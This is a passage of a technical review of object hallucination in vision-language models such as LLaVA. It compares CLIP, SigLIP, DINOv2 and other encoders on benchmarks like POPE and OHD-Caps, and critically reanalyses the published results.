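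| Image size | Visual tokens | VizWiz | TextVQA | GQA | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels | 256 | 49.8 | 54.4 | 62.8 | 64.9 |
| 336 pixels | 576 | 50.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 | 64.6 |
| 448 pixels | 1,024 | 49.7 | 60.3 | 63.9 | 64.2 |
| 560 pixels | 1,600 | 47.6 | 58.9 | 61.8 | 67.7 |
| 672 pixels | 2,304 | 46.6 | 57.0 | 61.8 | 65.7 |

Of the eight tasks, two scored best at 336 pixels, three at 448, three at 560 and none at 672. Part of the decline at higher resolutions may come from the encoder. CLIP's developers built it for 336 pixels, and Luo and colleagues adapted it to the other sizes by retraining only a small share of the model's parameters. A model designed for large images might keep improving up to a higher resolution.

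The number of tokens also matters less than the detail they carry. In *Plausible May Not Be Faithful*, quadrupling the number of vectors for the same 224-pixel image reduced hallucination, because each of the original 49 vectors had to summarize a large area. In Zhai and colleagues' 7B series, quadrupling the tokens from 576 to 2,304 did not change CHAIR-i. Perception Magnifier improved POPE accuracy without adding tokens.

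The size of the test images may explain some of the levelling off. Most of the COCO images that Cho and colleagues used are between 400 and 600 pixels high and wide. A 448-pixel input already keeps most of their detail, and a 672-pixel input mainly enlarges the image or adds padding. POPE and CHAIR therefore don't measure what higher resolution would do for a street scene photographed at 4,000 pixels, where a distant sign or bicycle might cover hundreds of pixels in the original and almost none after shrinking.

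Higher resolution should help most when the absent object would be small, such as a fork or a phone, or when something small in the image resembles another object. It can do little about a hallucinated refrigerator, which would fill much of the image at any resolution. Sun and colleagues' enlargement test is consistent with this for Qwen2-VL, which accepted 7.6% of the absent objects in the regular set before they doubled the size of the images and 7.7% afterwards.

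## Does the error start in the vision encoder?

Some of the error probably does start in the vision encoder, but the evidence on both sides is weaker than the researchers suggest. A stronger encoder can help only with errors that the encoder causes, either by missing something in the image or by registering something that isn't there. Several research groups have therefore tested CLIP, the encoder in LLaVA-1.5, without the language model.

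### One true caption among 28

CLIP's image encoder summarizes a picture as one vector, and its text encoder does the same for a caption. CLIP's score for how well the caption fits the picture is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which measures how closely they point in the same direction.

Liu, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Pretrained Vision-Language (CLIP) Models*, used this score to check whether CLIP confuses present and absent objects by itself. Their test, OHD-Caps, has 500 images from each of three collections: COCO, Flickr30K and NoCaps. The NoCaps images show kinds of object that COCO lacks. Each image has one correct caption and 27 wrong ones, which the researchers made in three steps:

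1. A segmentation program lists the objects in the image. The researchers then choose nine absent objects, three by each of POPE's methods (random, popular and adversarial).
2. GPT-4 inserts one, two or all three objects of a group into the correct caption. Three objects allow seven such combinations, so the three groups give 21 wrong captions.
3. GPT-4 removes one or two objects that are in the image, which gives six more. If the caption doesn't mention them, it alters some other detail.

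A model passes on an image if it gives the correct caption the highest of the 28 scores. Guessing would pass 3.6% of the time. ViT-L/14, the version of CLIP that vision-language models most often use, passed on 19.0% of images. The largest SigLIP passed on 39.6%, and the best model, BLIP2, passed on 48.7%.

CLIP passes only 19% of images on OHD-Caps, but a single wrong caption that scores higher than the correct one is enough to fail an image. If CLIP scored the correct caption above each wrong one 94% of the time, and the 27 comparisons were independent, it would pass on $0.94^{27} \approx 19\%$ of images. This estimate is rough because the comparisons aren't independent, but CLIP could be right about most individual objects and still do badly on OHD-Caps.

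### Retraining CLIP

Liu, Ji and colleagues blame CLIP's training. CLIP learned to match each image with its own caption rather than with the captions of other images, which usually describe something quite different. It could do this without learning whether a street scene also contains a chair. Their remedy is to add altered captions to the wrong answers during training. The main loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp(I \cdot T^{+}/\tau)}{\sum_{T} \exp(I \cdot T/\tau)}$$

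Here $I$ is the image vector, $T^{+}$ is the vector of the correct caption and $\tau$ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss separates the scores. The sum covers the correct caption, the captions of other images and the altered captions. A corresponding loss runs from text to image. There are also two smaller terms. One requires the correct caption to score higher than every wrong one by a margin, and the other requires the altered captions, which are partly right, to score higher than unrelated ones.

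Training on 16,000 images from COCO and Flickr30K raised the score of the 336-pixel version of CLIP that LLaVA-1.5 uses from 23.3% to 88.8%. The model did about as well on NoCaps as on COCO and Flickr30K, and its average accuracy on ordinary image classification barely changed (from 76.5% to 75.5%).

With only 160 training images, Liu, Ji and colleagues had already raised CLIP's score from about 20% to 60%. That seems too few images for an encoder to learn to detect objects it had been missing. More likely, much of the information was already in the image vectors, and CLIP learned to use it for this task.

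The researchers then trained LLaVA-1.5 from scratch with the retrained encoder. The table shows the model's results on POPE-style questions for all three collections, in percent. The last column is calculated from the published scores.

| Images | Encoder | Accuracy | Present objects accepted | Absent objects accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | original | 85.4 | 91.9 | 21.1 |
| COCO | retrained | 88.2 (corrected) | 85.1 | 8.7 |
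| Flickr30K | original | 73.7 | 96.9 | 49.5 |
| Flickr30K | retrained | 81.2 | 88.0 | 25.6 |
| NoCaps | original | 76.7 | 92.7 | 39.3 |
| NoCaps | retrained | 81.3 | 84.0 | 21.4 |

The published COCO accuracy for the retrained encoder, 81.2%, would be a drop, but it is probably a copying error. The precision, recall and yes-rate printed beside it imply an accuracy of about 88%, and 81.2% is also the Flickr30K figure.

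With that correction, false acceptances of absent objects fell by about half on every collection. LLaVA also denied more objects that were present, so part of the drop came from a general shift toward denying objects, but accuracy still rose by 3 to 8 points.

Captions improved much less. On COCO, CHAIR-s went from 56.4% to 55.0% and CHAIR-i from 14.9% to 14.5%, with the same coverage. Even with 1,000 captions per model, a 1.4-point difference in CHAIR-s would be within sampling error. The encoder's score on a test of invented objects rose from 23% to 89%, but LLaVA still invented nearly as many objects in its descriptions.

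The yes/no gains may also depend on the starting model. In *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2025) retrained CLIP with essentially the same losses and put it into LLaVA-1.5-7B. Accuracy on the three standard POPE sets rose by only 0.4 to 0.7 points. Their baseline already leaned towards "no", while Liu, Ji and colleagues' baseline answered "yes" to between 57% and 73% of the questions. Liu, Ji and colleagues' larger gains may therefore come partly from correcting a bias towards "yes".

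### The same image vector, with a better question

Oh and Hwang (2026), in *Do Vision Encoders Truly Explain Object Hallucination?*, argue that OHD-Caps underrates the encoder. Their alternative score, F-CLIPScore, requires no training:

1. A standard grammar program picks out the nouns in a caption.
2. CLIP scores the whole caption against the image, as before.
3. CLIP also scores each noun against the image separately.
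4. The final score is the average of all these numbers.

For a caption $S$ with nouns $n_1, \dots, n_N$, this is

$$\text{F-CLIPScore}(S) = \frac{\text{CLIP}(S) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{CLIP}(n_i)}{N+1}$$

Suppose a correct caption scores 0.30 as a whole and its four nouns average 0.22. A false version with an added chair scores 0.31 as a whole, so ordinary CLIP ranks it higher. But if "chair" alone scores only 0.15, averaging the whole-caption score with the individual noun scores gives 0.223 for the false caption and 0.236 for the correct one. Scoring each noun separately can therefore expose an invented object that a long caption's overall score obscures.

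Oh and Hwang compared several scoring methods on OHD-Caps, all using CLIP ViT-L/14. The figures are the percentage of images for which the correct caption ranked first.

| Scoring | COCO | Flickr30K | NoCaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole caption | 22.6 | 22.6 | 12.4 |
| Whole caption and verbs | 23.6 | 24.8 | 15.8 |
| Whole caption and noun phrases | 54.2 | 57.8 | 39.6 |
| Whole caption and nouns | 62.2 | 62.2 | 46.6 |
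| Whole caption, after retraining | 79.8 | 84.8 | 84.0 |

The first four rows use the same image vectors, so the image information that let CLIP reject the false captions in the fourth row was also available in the first, but the whole-caption score failed to capture it. The gain depends on using the right nouns. When Oh and Hwang replaced a fifth of them with random ones, the COCO score fell to 38.9%. Scoring the nouns also helped SigLIP and other encoders.

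This is good evidence that a low OHD-Caps score doesn't measure how much information an encoder captures. But it doesn't rule out encoder errors, because the retrained CLIP still scored 18 to 37 points higher. Some of that gap may come from the captions with objects removed, since averaging over nouns doesn't directly penalize a caption for omitting an object.

Oh and Hwang also report that retraining changed CLIP's text vectors noticeably but its image vectors relatively little. That would help explain the disappointing captions, because LLaVA uses CLIP's image encoder but not the improved text encoder.

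Two of their other arguments are weak. They cite the drop from 85.4% to 81.2% as a sign that the retrained encoder can make LLaVA worse, but that drop probably comes from the copying error. They also used their score to filter the data for LLaVA's first training stage, and POPE accuracy rose from 50.6% to 55.5%, but guessing gives 50%, and only one of the five filtering levels they tried showed a gain of that size.

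OHD-Caps has a model choose between finished captions, as Oh and Hwang acknowledge. A model that writes its own caption also has to select what to mention.

### How LLaVA can beat its own encoder

Jing and colleagues compared CLIP with LLaVA on POPE. For each image, CLIP scored two captions of the form "There is a/an {object} in the image", one naming a present object and the other an absent one, and was correct if the present object scored higher. LLaVA answered POPE's yes/no questions. In a third test, LLaVA's language model received a written list of the objects instead of the image. The table gives accuracy in percent.

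| | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, choosing between two objects | 83.3 | 87.3 | 86.0 |
| LLaVA-7B, yes/no | 87.4 | 86.6 | 85.1 |
| LLaVA-13B, yes/no | 91.3 | 88.3 | 84.3 |
| LLaVA-13B's language model, given a list of objects | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.3 |

On the random set, LLaVA-13B is 8 points ahead of the encoder it depends on. The order reverses on the adversarial set, but choosing between two objects is easier than answering yes or no, because CLIP only has to rank the objects and needs no cut-off for "present". Under the standard assumption that the strength of evidence for present and absent objects follows two bell curves of equal width, a yes/no accuracy of $a$ corresponds to a two-way accuracy of

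$$\Phi\big(\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(a)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. LLaVA-13B's scores would then be worth about 97% on the random set and 92% on the adversarial set, well above CLIP's on both.

LLaVA gets all its information about the image from the encoder, but it can still do better than CLIP's own matching. CLIP compares a caption with a single summary of the image, while LLaVA receives 576 patch vectors, and a fork that covers two patches may barely affect the summary. LLaVA was also trained to answer questions from those vectors, whereas CLIP's text encoder learned from short, noisy web captions. Context can also help, since a model that recognizes a beach can reject a randomly chosen object such as a refrigerator without checking the image for it, though the same shortcut would mislead it on the adversarial set.

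Matching text to an image isn't a fair test of what CLIP's image vectors contain. Although a high score shows that the information is there, a low score could result from the summary vector, the text encoder or the wording of the text.

Jing and colleagues reach a different conclusion. They attribute most of the error to the encoder or the connector, because the language model was almost perfect when given a written list of objects. But finding "chair" in a written list is much easier than finding one in 576 vectors. Their result does limit how much the language model's priors can explain, since those priors did not override clear evidence in words.

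The connector seems to lose little information. Jing and colleagues trained simple classifiers on LLaVA-13B's image vectors from before and after the connector. Accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, fell only from 72.0% to 70.8%. But those photographs mostly show one main object, so the connector might lose more information about small background objects.

### NoLan's test of the two parts

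*NoLan* contains the best-known experiment suggesting that the error starts mainly outside the vision encoder. The first half of the experiment tests CLIP alone on the questions from POPE's random set on COCO that LLaVA-1.5 got wrong. The similarity between the image and the text "A photo of a [object]" determines whether the object counts as present. CLIP answered 83.0% of these questions correctly, with a precision of 83.7% and a recall of 98.3%. *NoLan* concludes from this that the language model is mainly at fault.

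The published scores don't support that conclusion for object hallucination in the strict sense. If $s$ is the share of these questions about objects that are present, $p$ is precision and $r$ is recall, then

$$1 - \text{accuracy} = s\left(1 + \frac{r}{p} - 2r\right)$$

which gives $s \approx 82\%$. Most of the "hallucinations" are therefore cases in which LLaVA denied an object that was there. LLaVA's own precision and recall on this set, 92.1% and 72.8%, imply nearly the same share.

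CLIP scored 83.0%, hardly better than the 82% or so it would have scored by answering "yes" every time. On the 18% of questions where LLaVA had accepted an absent object, CLIP accepted it too about 85% of the time. On its own, this suggests that the encoder is the source of invented objects, but CLIP answered "yes" to about 96% of all the questions, so its cut-off for "present" was probably too low. A stricter cut-off might have given a different result.

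The second half compares LLaVA's probabilities for the next word with and without the image, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence averaged 1.20 for LLaVA's correct answers and 0.46 for its wrong ones, so the image had less influence when LLaVA was wrong. The paper attributes this to language priors. However, the probabilities would also stay close to their text-only values if the image's vectors did not clearly represent the object, so the perception account predicts the same pattern.

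*NoLan* then tries to reduce the influence of the prior directly. In the simpler of its two versions, the score for each possible next word $w$ becomes

$$s(w) = 2\,s_{\text{image and text}}(w) - s_{\text{text only}}(w)$$

The correction makes words that the model would favour without seeing the image less likely. The more elaborate version adjusts the size of the correction for each word and raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's average accuracy over POPE's three collections from 79.8% to 85.0%.

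Most of this gain could come from less random word choice. The baseline chose its words at random, as Ensemble Decoding's did, and Mao and colleagues' baseline without random choice had scored almost as well as *NoLan*. Doubling the image-based scores also makes the most probable word more likely to be chosen, whatever the text-only scores are. If the gain came from removing the prior instead, it would be strong evidence for the prior account.

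### Information that is present but unused

Even if the image vectors contain the right answer, the language model may not use it. Researchers often look for such information with a probe, a small classifier trained to read one fact from a model's internal vectors. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025) reports that probes were over 95% accurate at judging whether an object was present, on questions about images with some objects masked. The paper attributes the model's failure to use this information to its final output layer. The probes might partly have learned to recognize the masks, and in any case their accuracy shows only that a trained classifier can find the answer.

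A more direct test is to change the image and see whether the answer changes. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the part of the image that each question was about. Zhang tested six models on 83 examples, chosen because the blur had hardly affected Qwen3-VL's output. Probes on the models' encoders distinguished blurred from clear images with 72% to 79% accuracy, but the models' top answers changed in only 2% to 11% of cases. However, detecting blur is much easier than recognizing an object, and a blurred object may still be easy to recognize. Qwen2.5-VL-32B was insensitive to the blur about as often as the 7-billion-parameter version, so scale didn't obviously reduce the problem.

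The clearest demonstration is a counting test in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026), which used pairs of images such as an ordinary ostrich and one edited to have three legs. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the right number for 138 of 197 normal images but only 6 of the edited ones. When the 3-billion-parameter model wrongly gave the familiar number, a probe could read the correct count with over 50% confidence in at least one middle layer in 49.8% of cases. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the figure was 62.5%.

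The researchers then copied an internal vector from the run on the edited image into the run on the normal one. This had little effect at a middle layer, but at a late layer it moved the scores towards the edited count. So the information was often present well before it affected the answer. In the other 38% to 50% of errors, the probe didn't find the correct count with that confidence, so the model may have failed to perceive it. It is an open question whether these findings about extra legs also apply to absent objects.

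Sometimes the false object is already in the visual tokens. *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a photograph of a skateboarder for which LLaVA mentioned a bench that wasn't there. A probe found a high probability of "bench" at some of the image tokens before LLaVA had written anything. This is one example, but a better encoder might prevent this kind of error.

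Information can also get lost after the encoder. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that the vectors inside LLaVA-OneVision's language model did worse than the original SigLIP encoder on three of six probing tasks, all three of which involved separating objects from their surroundings.

*Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) sorts errors by cause into three classes. An error counts as a "prior-override" if it matches the model's general bias, such as a wrong "yes" from a model that says "yes" too often. Any other error counts as "encoded-but-disconnected" if the correct answer was readable in the middle layers, and as a "perception failure" if it wasn't. So whenever a yes-leaning model says an absent object is present, the error is classed as a prior-override, even if the encoder registered nothing useful. The classification therefore can't show how many of that model's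 object hallucinations start in the encoder.

On balance, the evidence suggests that some errors start in the vision encoder and others start elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found that susceptibility to misleading prompts and failures of perception varied from model to model. In *Beyond Language Priors* (2026), LLaVA-1.5-7B's POPE accuracy was 82.2% with a weaker encoder and 86.4% with a stronger one, so the encoder affects yes/no answers. A more direct test of its role in hallucination would train a probe on the 576 vectors LLaVA receives for each image, then apply it to different images, using only the questions on which LLaVA accepts an absent object. If the probe correctly classified those objects as absent, a stronger encoder would be the wrong remedy for those errors.

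## Does a stronger vision encoder, or several together, reduce it?

Stronger vision encoders tend to make yes/no answers about objects slightly more accurate, and adding DINOv2 to CLIP or SigLIP improves them by about one more point. But much of the variation in the largest comparison of encoders looks like noise, and researchers have hardly tested whether a better encoder reduces invented objects in free-form descriptions.

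### What CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2 learn

CLIP learns from captioned web images to match each image with its own caption rather than with the captions of other images in the same batch.

SigLIP learns from the same kind of data, but its loss treats every combination of an image and a caption as a separate yes/no question about whether the two belong together:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(z_{ij}\,(t\, I_i \cdot T_j + b)\big)$$

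Here $I_i$ and $T_j$ are the vectors of image $i$ and caption $j$, and $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a true pair and −1 otherwise. The function $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability, and $t$ and $b$ are learned numbers. SigLIP2, the later version, also learns to write captions and fill in hidden parts of images.

DINOv2 is trained without text. Two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, process different crops of the same image, and the student learns to predict the teacher's output. The student also predicts the teacher's vectors for patches hidden from the student. The teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the student's, so training needs no labels.

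An encoder trained to match images with captions needs only the visual detail that captions contain. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) compares two photographs of small birds on branches. Their captions are almost interchangeable, with a cosine similarity of 0.97, but their image vectors from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, have a similarity of −0.06. An encoder trained on captions could discard most of what distinguishes the two photographs. Gideoni and colleagues argue that this mismatch between images and text will persist at any scale, though they don't study object hallucination.

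DINOv2 has the opposite weakness, because nothing in its training connects images with words. Its training images also lack many of the sketches and diagrams found on the web. When Karamcheti and colleagues put each encoder into the same 7-billion-parameter model at 224 pixels, DINOv2 scored 12.6% on the text-reading test TextVQA, against 36.6% for CLIP and 40.5% for SigLIP. On POPE, DINOv2 scored 84.8%, CLIP 85.8% and SigLIP 85.1%. The model with DINOv2 was much worse at reading text, but DINOv2 apparently loses very little of the information about whether an object is present.

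### Image pairs that CLIP confuses

The best-known case against CLIP is *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), which tested the models of late 2023. The researchers searched two large image collections for pairs that CLIP encodes almost identically (cosine similarity above 0.95) but DINOv2 encodes differently (below 0.6). They chose 150 pairs and wrote 300 simple questions about the visible differences, such as whether a dog faces left or right. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly, so guessing would score 25%. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. LLaVA-1.5 got 24.7% of the pairs right, and only GPT-4V and Gemini beat chance.

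To find out whether larger CLIP models fix the problem, the researchers sorted the differences into nine patterns, with 15 pairs for each, and tested ten CLIP-type models. The original CLIP matched 19.3% of the pairs to the right descriptions, compared with 39.3% for the best model, which has about 1 billion parameters, and 33.3% for the largest, which has 5 billion. The paper concludes that scaling helped only with the pattern for colour and appearance and the one for an object's state. The pattern closest to object hallucination is the presence of specific features, where the original CLIP got 2 of 15 pairs right and the best models got 4, but 15 pairs are too few to show a trend. Raising SigLIP's resolution from 224 to 384 pixels didn't help either, as its score went from 37.8% to 37.0%.

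As a remedy, the researchers proposed giving the language model visual tokens from both CLIP and DINOv2, interleaved in their original positions. In the original LLaVA, this raised the share of correct pairs from 5.5% to 16.7%. Part of this gain comes from the test's design, because the researchers had selected pairs that DINOv2 could tell apart. POPE has no such bias, but the original LLaVA scored 50.0% on it before the change and 51.0% after. A model that always answered "yes" would score about the same, so these results are not evidence about either encoder.

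The LLaVA-1.5 results are more informative. With DINOv2 added, the model's POPE score rose from 85.9% to 86.3%, and the number of pairs it got right rose from 37 to 42 out of 150. Both gains could be due to chance. The version with DINOv2 used 224-pixel images, while the baseline used 336-pixel images, so the comparison may slightly understate what DINOv2 adds.

A simpler way to mix the two is to take a weighted average of their vectors. With DINOv2 making up 75% of the mix, the original LLaVA got 18.7% of the pairs right, but its score for open-ended answers fell from 81.8 to 75.8.

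### Changing one part at a time

Karamcheti and colleagues kept the training data and recipe fixed and changed one part of the model at a time. The table gives POPE accuracy in percent. All models in the table take images padded to a square and, except where stated, use a 7-billion-parameter language model.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP replaced with SigLIP, both at 224 pixels | 85.8 | 85.1 |
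| CLIP replaced with DINOv2, both at 224 pixels | 85.8 | 84.8 |
| CLIP from 224 to 336 pixels | 85.8 | 86.6 |
| SigLIP from 224 to 384 pixels | 85.1 | 86.8 |
| DINOv2 added to CLIP at 336 pixels | 86.6 | 87.7 |
| DINOv2 added to SigLIP at 384 pixels | 86.8 | 87.9 |
| Language model from 7 to 13 billion parameters | 86.6 | 87.0 |

The best score in these experiments, 88.3%, came from DINOv2 and SigLIP together at 384 pixels, with images squeezed into a square instead of padded. SigLIP alone scored 86.5% under the same conditions and 85.1% at 224 pixels. Of the 3.2-point total gain, 1.4 points came with the higher resolution and 1.8 with the second encoder.

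These differences are small. POPE has about 9,000 questions, so the standard error of a difference between two models is about 0.5 points. Training adds more variation. When Karamcheti and colleagues trained the same model for 1, 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 3 passes through the data, its accuracy was 86.6%, 86.8%, 87.8%, 87.0% and 86.9%. The jump at 1.5 passes is as large as the gain from adding DINOv2 to CLIP.

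I think the benefit of DINOv2 is real all the same, because it appears in every comparison.

In all six pairings, 7-billion-parameter models with DINOv2 beat their single-encoder counterparts by 0.3 to 1.8 points. DINOv2 also helps models locate objects. On RefCOCO, where a model has to draw a box around a described object, adding DINOv2 to SigLIP raised accuracy from 61.4% to 73.9%. However, adding it to CLIP lowered TextVQA accuracy from 49.7% to 15.7%. With SigLIP, TextVQA accuracy fell only from 54.9% to 52.2%.

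Training the vision encoder instead of keeping its weights frozen lowered POPE accuracy from 86.6% to 83.8%.

In *LLaVA-MORE*, Cocchi, Moratelli and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison with newer language models. They also tested a multi-scale method that encodes the image at one, two and three times the normal size, cut into 1, 4 and 9 pieces respectively. The method pools the results and joins the vectors end to end, which triples their length but keeps the number of visual tokens the same. The table gives POPE scores in percent.

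| Vision encoder | Phi-4, 3.8 billion parameters | Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, 224 pixels | 85.5 | 85.3 |
| CLIP, 336 pixels | 85.9 | 86.8 |
| SigLIP, 384 pixels | 86.4 | 86.1 |
| SigLIP2, 384 pixels | 86.5 | 86.1 |
| CLIP, multi-scale | 86.9 | 86.1 |
| SigLIP2, multi-scale | 87.4 | 86.7 |

Replacing CLIP with SigLIP2 raised the POPE score by 0.6 points with the smaller language model and lowered it by 0.7 with the larger one. The multi-scale method raised the score in three of four cases, by 0.6 to 1.0 points, and lowered it in the fourth. SigLIP2 was better at reading text, scoring 66.7% on TextVQA against 60.7% for CLIP when paired with Gemma 2, but it was not consistently better on POPE.

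Changing the language model had no consistent effect either. With CLIP as the encoder, Gemma 2 scored 86.0% on POPE at 2 billion parameters and 86.8% at 9 billion, while LLaMA-3.1 scored 85.1% at 8 billion. Of Cocchi and colleagues' three larger models, only the one with Gemma 2 scored higher than LLaVA-1.5-7B, which scored 85.6%. They nevertheless write that their models are less prone to object hallucination than earlier versions of LLaVA.

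### Seventy encoders and three language models

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison, in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They paired 70 encoder configurations with three small language models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen3-1.7B and SmolLM2-1.7B, and trained all 210 combinations with the same recipe, keeping the encoders frozen. Their POPE score is F1 on a fixed sample of up to 1,000 questions.

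Higher resolution appears to make one model much worse. With Qwen2.5, the largest SigLIP2 encoder, ViT-G, scored 91.2% at 256 pixels and 84.7% at 384. With Qwen3, the same change raised the score from 87.9% to 91.8%. The table gives results for four sizes of SigLIP2, from smallest to largest.

| SigLIP2 encoder | Qwen2.5, 256 px | Qwen2.5, 384 px | Qwen2.5, 512 px | Qwen3, 256 px | Qwen3, 384 px | Qwen3, 512 px |
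|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 82.0 | 89.3 | 88.7 | 89.7 | 74.8 | 86.3 |
| ViT-L | 89.3 | 89.7 | 91.4 | 83.1 | 90.1 | 79.0 |
| So400m | 91.6 | 91.6 | 84.9 | 90.4 | 86.6 | 87.6 |
| ViT-G | 91.2 | 84.7 | – | 87.9 | 91.8 | – |

The choice of questions can't explain swings this large, because the standard error of a difference here is only about 1.5 points. Worse perception probably doesn't explain ViT-G's drop with Qwen2.5 either, because at 384 pixels that model's TextVQA score rose from 39.5% to 50.3% and its score on general questions about images (VQAv2) stayed at 68.1%.

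A change in how readily the model answers "yes" could account for the drop. This tendency clearly affects other scores in the study. Eight of the 210 models have exactly the same F1, 66.28%, which is about what a model would get by always answering "yes". One of them, which pairs SmolLM2 with So400m at 512 pixels, scored 40.9% on TextVQA, so it could evidently use its image input. The same encoder with Qwen2.5 had an F1 of 84.9%.

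The other possible explanation is training noise, which could itself change a model's answering habits. Some runs seem to have gone wrong. With Qwen3, for example, ViT-L scored 45.2% on TextVQA at 384 pixels but 12.1% at 512, and its POPE score fell by 11 points. Yang and colleagues report one run for each combination and no yes-rates, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right for ViT-G.

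Averaging over several runs removes some of the noise. Across the four encoders and both Qwen models, the mean F1 is 88.2% at 256 pixels and 87.3% at 384, which shows no benefit from higher resolution. Averaged over those two resolutions and both language models, F1 is 83.9% for ViT-B, 88.1% for ViT-L, 90.0% for So400m and 88.9% for ViT-G. Larger encoders may therefore help, up to So400m, although one bad run accounts for much of ViT-B's lower score.

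MetaCLIP, an open family built on CLIP's method, allows a cleaner test of size because three of its encoders share the same training data, image size and patch size. From smallest to largest, they scored 81.0%, 88.7% and 88.5% with Qwen2.5, but 85.5%, 86.8% and 84.2% with Qwen3. More training data did not reliably help either. With Qwen2.5, a smaller MetaCLIP encoder scored 86.8% when trained on 400 million image-caption pairs and 79.0% when trained on 2.5 billion.

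### Object information in the image vectors

Another approach is to measure how much object information a model's image vectors contain and check whether it predicts hallucination. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Multimodal Hallucination with Parameter-Free Representation Alignment*, did this for ten open models, without training a probe:

1. For each image, they find the 100 most similar images according to the model's vectors.
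2. They find the 100 images that share the most labelled objects with it, according to human annotators.
3. The score is the average overlap between the two sets.

This score correlated with accuracy on POPE-style questions at 0.78 on one image collection and 0.70 on another. For language model size, the correlations were only 0.14 and 0.03. This supports the view that the quality of the visual input matters more than language model size, at least for yes/no questions.

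The evidence is thin, though, because the ten models also differ in training data and design. The researchers took the vectors after the connector, and the type of connector correlated with accuracy almost as strongly on the first collection (0.73), so some of the encoder's apparent effect may come from the connector.

### State-space encoders

All the encoders so far are transformers or close relatives, which compare every patch with every other. A state-space model instead scans the patches in order, in several directions, and updates a running summary. *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla, 2026) tests such encoders in Karamcheti and colleagues' set-up with a 7-billion-parameter language model. For a fair comparison, every encoder was trained to classify the same labelled photographs, took 224-pixel images and produced 196 visual tokens.

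| Encoder | Design | Parameters (millions) | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | transformer | 22 to 87 | 75.9 to 77.8 |
| MaxViT | convolutions and attention | 31 to 212 | 76.3 to 76.8 |
| MambaVision | state-space layers and attention | 32 to 242 | 69.6 to 74.5 |
| VMamba | state-space | 30 to 80 | 80.8 to 82.2 |

VMamba led by at least 3 points at every size. MambaVision also has state-space layers but scored lowest, so those layers alone don't explain VMamba's lead. In both the VMamba and ViT families, the largest encoder scored lowest. Even the best VMamba scored well below the 85.8% that Karamcheti and colleagues got from CLIP at the same resolution, which suggests that what an encoder is trained on matters more than this choice of architecture.

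Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla also tried encoders further trained to find or outline objects. A VMamba trained to detect objects in COCO reached 86.5% on POPE, but POPE's questions cover the same 80 kinds of object in COCO photographs, so this training closely resembles practice for the test. Training on ADE20K, a different collection, is less open to that objection. Encoders trained on it scored 83.7% to 84.4%, compared with 80.8% to 82.2% before this training, but they also received larger images and produced about five times as many tokens.

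### From yes/no answers to descriptions

A gain of a few points on POPE doesn't even establish that a model accepts fewer absent objects. Karamcheti and colleagues' best model was 3.2 points more accurate than SigLIP at 224 pixels. By the formula for absent objects, the change in the share accepted is

$$-2 \times 3.2 + \text{change in recall}$$

percentage points. If recall stayed the same, the model accepted 6.4 points fewer absent objects. If recall rose by 6.4 points, it accepted just as many as before and only found more of the objects that were there. None of the encoder comparisons in this section reports the figures needed to tell these cases apart.

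The link to hallucination in descriptions is weaker still. Karamcheti and colleagues found that models built on Vicuna, a language model tuned for conversation, wrote longer answers and were more prone to hallucination than those built on Llama 2. In one example, the Vicuna version wrongly described a man as also holding a knife. Yet the two 7-billion-parameter versions had nearly identical POPE scores of 86.6% and 86.7%.

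Yang and colleagues scored their models' captions with CIDEr, which can favour a caption with an invented object, as in Rohrbach and colleagues' bench example. CIDEr and POPE scores also moved independently. When the resolution of So400m, paired with Qwen2.5, increased from 256 to 512 pixels, F1 on POPE fell by 6.7 points while the CIDEr score on COCO rose from 74.2 to 85.1.

Few encoder comparisons count invented objects in free descriptions, partly because caption length affects the count. Wang and colleagues tried two tests of free-form answers and dropped them because both strongly favoured models that wrote less. The two exceptions, described earlier, are the test of smaller patches in *Plausible May Not Be Faithful*, which reduced invented objects, and the retraining of CLIP for LLaVA-1.5, which barely did. Both compared versions of CLIP, so they don't show whether replacing CLIP with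 SigLIP, or adding DINOv2, would reduce invented objects in long descriptions.

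## What explains the gains when everything changes at once?

Changes in training probably explain more of the gains than a larger language model does, at least for LLaVA. A new release often combines a different language model, higher image resolution, a retrained encoder and new data. The main study that tries to separate these changes found its largest gain between two versions of LLaVA with the same language model. Many of its other comparisons are too small or too mixed to support its conclusions.

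### Questions about paired images

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes LVLMs Hallucinate Less?*, built a test called CoSimUE from 500 COCO photographs and 502 edited versions. It covers three kinds of error:

- **Expected companions.** GPT-5 reads a photograph's caption and lists objects that often appear in such a scene but that the caption doesn't mention. An image generator then redraws the photograph from a caption that includes them. A typical question is whether there is a seagull in the image.
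- **Look-alikes.** The generator keeps the original caption but starts from a slightly disturbed version of the photograph, so small details come out differently. The questions test whether a model mistakes one thing for another that resembles it.
- **Unanswerable questions.** These ask for something the image can't reveal, such as the name of a car's owner or whether white clothing is pure cotton.

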